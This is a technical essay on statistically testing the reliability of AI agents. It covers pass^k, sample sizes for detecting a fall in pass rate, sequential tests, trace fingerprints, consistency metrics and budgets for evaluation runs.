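An agent that does the same job every day has to succeed repeatedly. If its runs are independent and each passes with probability $p$, the probability that all $k$ runs pass is $p^k$, written pass^k in benchmarks. At a pass rate of 90 percent, the probability of passing eight runs in a row is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs passes, $1-(1-p)^k$, so it overstates the reliability of an agent whose users get only one attempt.

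*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when some tasks in a suite are harder than others, raising the average pass rate to the power $k$ underestimates the average chance of passing a task $k$ times in a row. For example, if an agent always passes one task and passes another 80 percent of the time, its average pass rate is 90 percent. Raising that to the eighth power gives $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, but the agent's average chance of passing a task eight times in a row is $(1 + 0.8^8)/2 \approx 0.58$.

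In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5 percent of its runs on 507 business tasks, and passed 47.5 percent of the tasks in all 20 attempts. If its pass rate had been 66.5 percent on every task, the second figure would have been about 0.03 percent, so there were evidently many tasks that it almost never failed. Kimi-K3 passed 57.4 percent of its runs but only 17.6 percent of the tasks every time, so the gap between the two models grew from 9 points to 30. Such drops happen even at temperature 0. Srivastava (2026), in *CFAgentBench*, tested agents on 40 tasks from the finance departments of construction companies, and the best agent fell from 67 percent on single runs to 38 percent when it had to pass all five.

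A tester can estimate pass^k from $m$ runs with $c$ passes by calculating the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only passes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$. With 8 passes in 10 runs and $k=5$, this is $56/252 \approx 0.22$. Raising the observed pass rate to the fifth power gives $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. This shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average, because overestimating the pass rate raises the fifth power more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

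### Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent

Suppose the shop's agent handles 90 percent of cancellations correctly, and the team rewrites its instructions. The team wants to know if the pass rate has fallen to 80 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants a 90 percent chance of noticing a fall to 80 percent.

Over $n$ runs, the observed rate varies around the true one with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is $0.3/\sqrt{n}$ for a true rate of 90 percent and $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ for 80 percent. Assume first that the team knows the old rate exactly. It reports a fall if the observed rate is below a cut-off $c$, which has to meet two conditions:

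$$c = 0.9 - 1.645 \cdot \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{(5 percent false alarms)}, \qquad c = 0.8 + 1.282 \cdot \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{(90 percent detection)}.$$

Setting the two equal gives $\sqrt{n} = (0.4935 + 0.5126)/0.1 \approx 10.06$, so the team needs about 102 runs. The cut-off is about 85 percent, so the team reports a fall if 16 or more of them fail.

If the team has to estimate the old rate as well, both estimates vary, and their variances add up:

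$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \, (0.9 \cdot 0.1 + 0.8 \cdot 0.2)}{0.1^2} \approx 215 \text{ runs per version}.$$

The size of the fall matters more than anything else:

| Fall from 90% to | Runs, if the old rate is known | Runs per version, if both are sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14 | 32 |
| 80% | 102 | 215 |
| 85% | 362 | 746 |

Sheffler used ten runs per setup to compare two teams of agents, which is only enough to reveal a very large difference. Developers comparing a new version of an agent with an old one can reuse the old version's runs, but only if nothing else has changed since, including the provider's model and the simulated customer.

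Mistakes in the check increase the number of runs needed. Suppose the check fails 5 percent of good runs and passes 20 percent of faulty ones. True success rates of 90 and 80 percent are then measured as 87.5 and 80 percent, and the team needs 199 runs instead of 102 to tell them apart. More runs give a more precise estimate of the check's pass rate, but they don't correct the bias its mistakes introduce.

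If a suite has 50 scenarios, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, at least one will give a false alarm 92 percent of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by 50, which raises the number of runs needed per scenario from 102 to about 208. Pooling all scenarios into one average takes far fewer runs, but if one of the 50 scenarios falls from 90 percent to zero, the average drops by only 1.8 points. As a compromise, *CASPER* (2026) looks for regressions in groups of similar cases. The shop could have one group for cancellations and another for refunds.

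### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

A team could save runs by checking the results as they come in and stopping early. But it can't stop the first time an ordinary confidence interval excludes 90 percent, because every check adds another chance of a false alarm. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also makes the point that early stopping is reliable only with a rule designed for it.

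The classic rule is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *AgentAssay* adapts for agents. The test keeps a running score of how much better a pass rate of 80 percent fits the results than one of 90 percent. For the shop, each pass adds $\ln(0.8/0.9) \approx -0.118$ and each failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.693$. The team stops and accepts the new version if the score falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95) \approx -2.25$, or stops and reports a fall in the pass rate if it rises to $\ln(0.90/0.05) \approx 2.89$.

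Twenty passes in a row are therefore enough to accept the new version, and five failures at the start are enough to reject it. One failure cancels about six passes. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90 or 80 percent, roughly half of the fixed 102. *AgentAssay* gives 52 and 34 for the same settings, which doesn't match its own formulas. At a true rate of 85 percent, the score hardly drifts, so the average rises to nearly 80 runs. Some tests take more than 102, so a team needs a maximum number of runs, after which the verdict is "inconclusive".

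Another option is a confidence sequence, which *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a series of intervals that stay valid however often the tester checks the results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that such methods require the test items to be in random order and the model to stay the same during the test. If the easy scenarios came first, a faulty agent could pass before it reached the hard ones. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point varies from one test to the next, and that someone still has to decide how large a drop matters.

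### What *AgentAssay* measured

The *AgentAssay* report, from March 2026, describes 7,605 runs with five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), at a total cost of $227. Its main comparison covers four of the models:

| Method | Average new runs per check | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential test of passes and failures | 22 | 0% |
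| Sequential test plus trace features | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system with recorded traces | 0 | 94% |

The sequential test saved 78 percent of the runs, but only because no agent failed. Each pass moves the score towards acceptance by the same amount, so every test stopped after exactly 22 runs. An agent that fails one run in ten would need more runs, as the calculation for the shop shows.

The trace features form what the paper calls a behavioural fingerprint. A program reduces each trace to 14 numbers, which cover the mix of tools, the number of steps, the length of the output, errors and cost. It then compares the average fingerprints $\bar{f}_b$ and $\bar{f}_c$ of $n_b$ baseline runs and $n_c$ new runs by Hotelling's test:

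$$T^2 = \frac{n_b n_c}{n_b + n_c} \, (\bar{f}_b - \bar{f}_c)^\top S^{-1} (\bar{f}_b - \bar{f}_c).$$

The matrix $S$ describes how much each number normally varies from run to run and how the numbers vary together. A large $T^2$ means the two sets differ by more than this variation would explain.

The experiment behind the 86 and 0 percent figures contained no regressions, so the contrast between them isn't a strong argument for fingerprints. The pass rate stayed at 100 percent throughout, which makes 0 percent the right result for the methods that count passes and failures. The paper states that experiments with deliberate regressions are still in preparation, and it doesn't describe any change to an agent between the baseline and the new runs. If both sets of runs came from the same version, the 86 percent would be a rate of false alarms. The paper's text also gives a different figure for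 the same method, 79 percent.

Even a real change in the traces isn't necessarily for the worse. If a new version of the shop's agent looked up every order again after cancelling it, as in run 2, its fingerprint would shift although its work was still correct. A shorter goodbye would also shift the fingerprint. And the fingerprint could miss a serious fault, because it doesn't include argument values. An agent that began to cancel A71 instead of A17 would have the same mix of tools and the same number of steps. A shifted fingerprint is a good reason to read some traces, but a team that blocked releases because of it would often block harmless changes.

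### Why recorded traces can't test a new version

*AgentAssay*'s claim to save 100 percent of the cost comes from the last row of the table. The full system reaches its verdicts from existing traces, so it needs no new runs. But these traces record only what the old version did and, like the scripted responses in the previous section, don't change when the agent's instructions change.

One of the paper's own theorems states that stored traces are in general not enough to detect a regression in a version that hasn't run yet, and that only the baseline half of the comparison can come from storage. The zero runs in the table can therefore apply to other kinds of analysis, such as measuring coverage or looking for broken rules in past runs, but not to testing whether a new version is worse.

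Recorded traces are still useful for testing the checks. If the shop writes a new order rule, it can apply the rule to a thousand old traces at almost no cost and see how many correct runs the rule would have failed.

### How much one run resembles the next

A team can also measure directly how much an agent's runs differ from one another. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, separate two kinds of difference. The first is in which tools the agent uses and how often. If $p$ and $q$ are the shares of each tool in two runs and $m$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

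$$d_{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}.$$

The second is in the order of the calls. The Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, divided here by the length of the longer sequence. Both distances are 0 for identical runs and at most 1. The table compares run 1 in the shop with four others:

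| Run compared with run 1 | Tool mix | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Run 2 (extra lookup, correct) | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Run 3 (no cancellation) | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Run 4 (no verification) | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Same three calls in reverse | 0 | 0.67 |

The reversed run cancels the order before verifying the customer, and only the order measure notices. Neither measure indicates which runs are correct.

Raj and colleagues applied both measures to two agents, GPT-5-mini in Codex and Kimi-K2 in a harness called OpenHands. They changed the wording of a task or its surroundings without changing what the agent had to achieve. They report the results as similarities, where 1 means identical. When they moved the description of a coding problem into a simulated issue tracker, the OpenHands agent solved only 25 percent of the tasks. Its tool mix scored 0.93, but its order score was 0.55. Part of that difference may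 be legitimate, since an agent must make different calls to fetch the description from a new place.

On BFCL's tasks, switching the data format from JSON to XML cut OpenHands' accuracy to 0.1 percent and its tool-mix score to 0.60. The cause was malformed XML, with missing brackets and mismatched tags. The lower tool-mix score was a sign of a real fault, but the accuracy alone would have been enough to show it. On a set of data-processing tasks, Codex used tools consistently, with a tool-mix score of 0.96 to 0.98, but its accuracy was low.

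The working paper also calculates order scores with late differences between runs weighted more heavily. This raised Codex's score on the coding tasks from 0.58 to 0.74, so its runs differed mostly near the start, when an agent is still exploring. It lowered OpenHands' score on the data tasks from 0.43 to 0.36, which suggests that its runs differed near the end, where differences are more likely to affect the result. This could help a developer decide which part of a trace to read first.

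The paper's significance tests are less helpful. The null hypothesis for the output test is that an agent is perfectly consistent, which a single pair of differing outcomes disproves. The trajectory scores also leave out most of a tool call's contents, which the researchers name as a weakness.

### What each part costs

| Part | Cost | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | 5 to 8 minutes per rule, by the estimate in *Executable Governance for AI* | once, and when a rule changes |
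| Resettable environment | engineering time, depending on the number of tools | once, plus upkeep |
| Live runs | from a few cents to tens of dollars each | every test of a new version |
| Model judge | a few cents per trace | every trace it judges |
| Human review | 10.8 minutes per task in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues | every trace a person reads |
| Code checks | a fraction of a second of computing | every trace |

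The cost of the environment is the hardest to estimate. According to Srivastava, each simulated application must build its starting data, offer its tools, save and exactly restore its full state, list the differences between two states, and log every attempt to move money without carrying it out. Srivastava's benchmark has 35 applications but only about nine basic types, such as banks and payroll systems, so several applications can use much of the same code. A simulated shop with three tools and one database takes far less work to build.

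Live runs can account for most of an evaluation's cost even when models do all the grading. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for web research, collecting the runs cost an estimated $1,812. Building the grading criteria and checking sources cost $677, and grading with two judges and an arbiter cost $454.

### A budget for 50 scenarios

Suppose the shop has 50 scenarios and wants to detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent in each, with a known baseline and no correction for multiple testing. The budget uses these prices:

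- **Live run: $0.285.** Srivastava's 200 runs of 40 tasks used 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, or about 49,500 and 1,500 per run. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.
- **Judge call: $0.0625.** The judge uses the same model, reads a trace of 10,000 tokens once and writes 500. It costs less than the run because the harness sends the growing prompt to the agent's model again at every step.
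- **Staff time: $60 an hour.** At 10.8 minutes, one reviewed trace costs $10.80.

The token counts for the judge and the hourly rate are assumptions. Preparing the suite takes about 16 hours for 150 rules and, say, 40 hours for the environment, or roughly $3,400 once. Each release then costs:

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Live runs | 50 × 102 = 5,100 | $1,454 |
| Judge calls | 5,100 | $319 |
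| Human review | 25 traces | $270 |
| Code checks | 5,100 | about $0 |
| **Total** | | **$2,043** |

Live runs make up 71 percent of the total cost, and by the third release they have cost more than the preparation. The cost of the judge also rises with the number of runs, since each run produces another trace to judge. Human review costs little only because people read just 25 of the 5,100 traces. Reading all of them would take 918 hours and cost about $55,000.

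The number of runs has more influence on the budget than anything else the team can choose:

| Plan | Live runs | Cost of live runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per scenario, judged as one pool | 250 | $71 |
| Sequential test, 54 per scenario on average | 2,700 | $770 |
| Fixed 102 per scenario, known baseline | 5,100 | $1,454 |
| 215 per scenario for each of two versions | 21,500 | $6,128 |

The shop could also lower the price of each run. At the prices *TraceBench* lists for MiniMax M2.7, a run with the same number of tokens costs less than two cents, but the shop would learn little from it about the model its customers will use. Caching is a better way to save. The provider charges a tenth of the normal price for input that Opus 4.6 has recently processed, and most of an agent's prompt is repeated from the previous step. If 80 percent of the input came from the cache, a run would cost about 11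 cents instead of 28.5.

Some researchers try to shorten runs or do fewer of them. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops a run partway and predicts its outcome from the trace so far. This is risky for faults that appear late. For example, runs 1 and 3 in the shop are identical until the agent either cancels the order or doesn't. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates an agent's full score from a subset of the questions, but doesn't measure how many regressions the subset would miss.

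*AgentAssay* assumes that a complex run costs $5 to $15, and estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Its own runs cost about three cents each. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports average costs of $3.90 to $89.90 per task, depending on the model, for agents that do long AI research and development tasks. At $89.90 per run, the shop's 5,100 runs would cost about $458,000. A team with an agent this expensive will have to settle for a few runs per scenario, and can expect to detect only large drops in performance on any one scenario.
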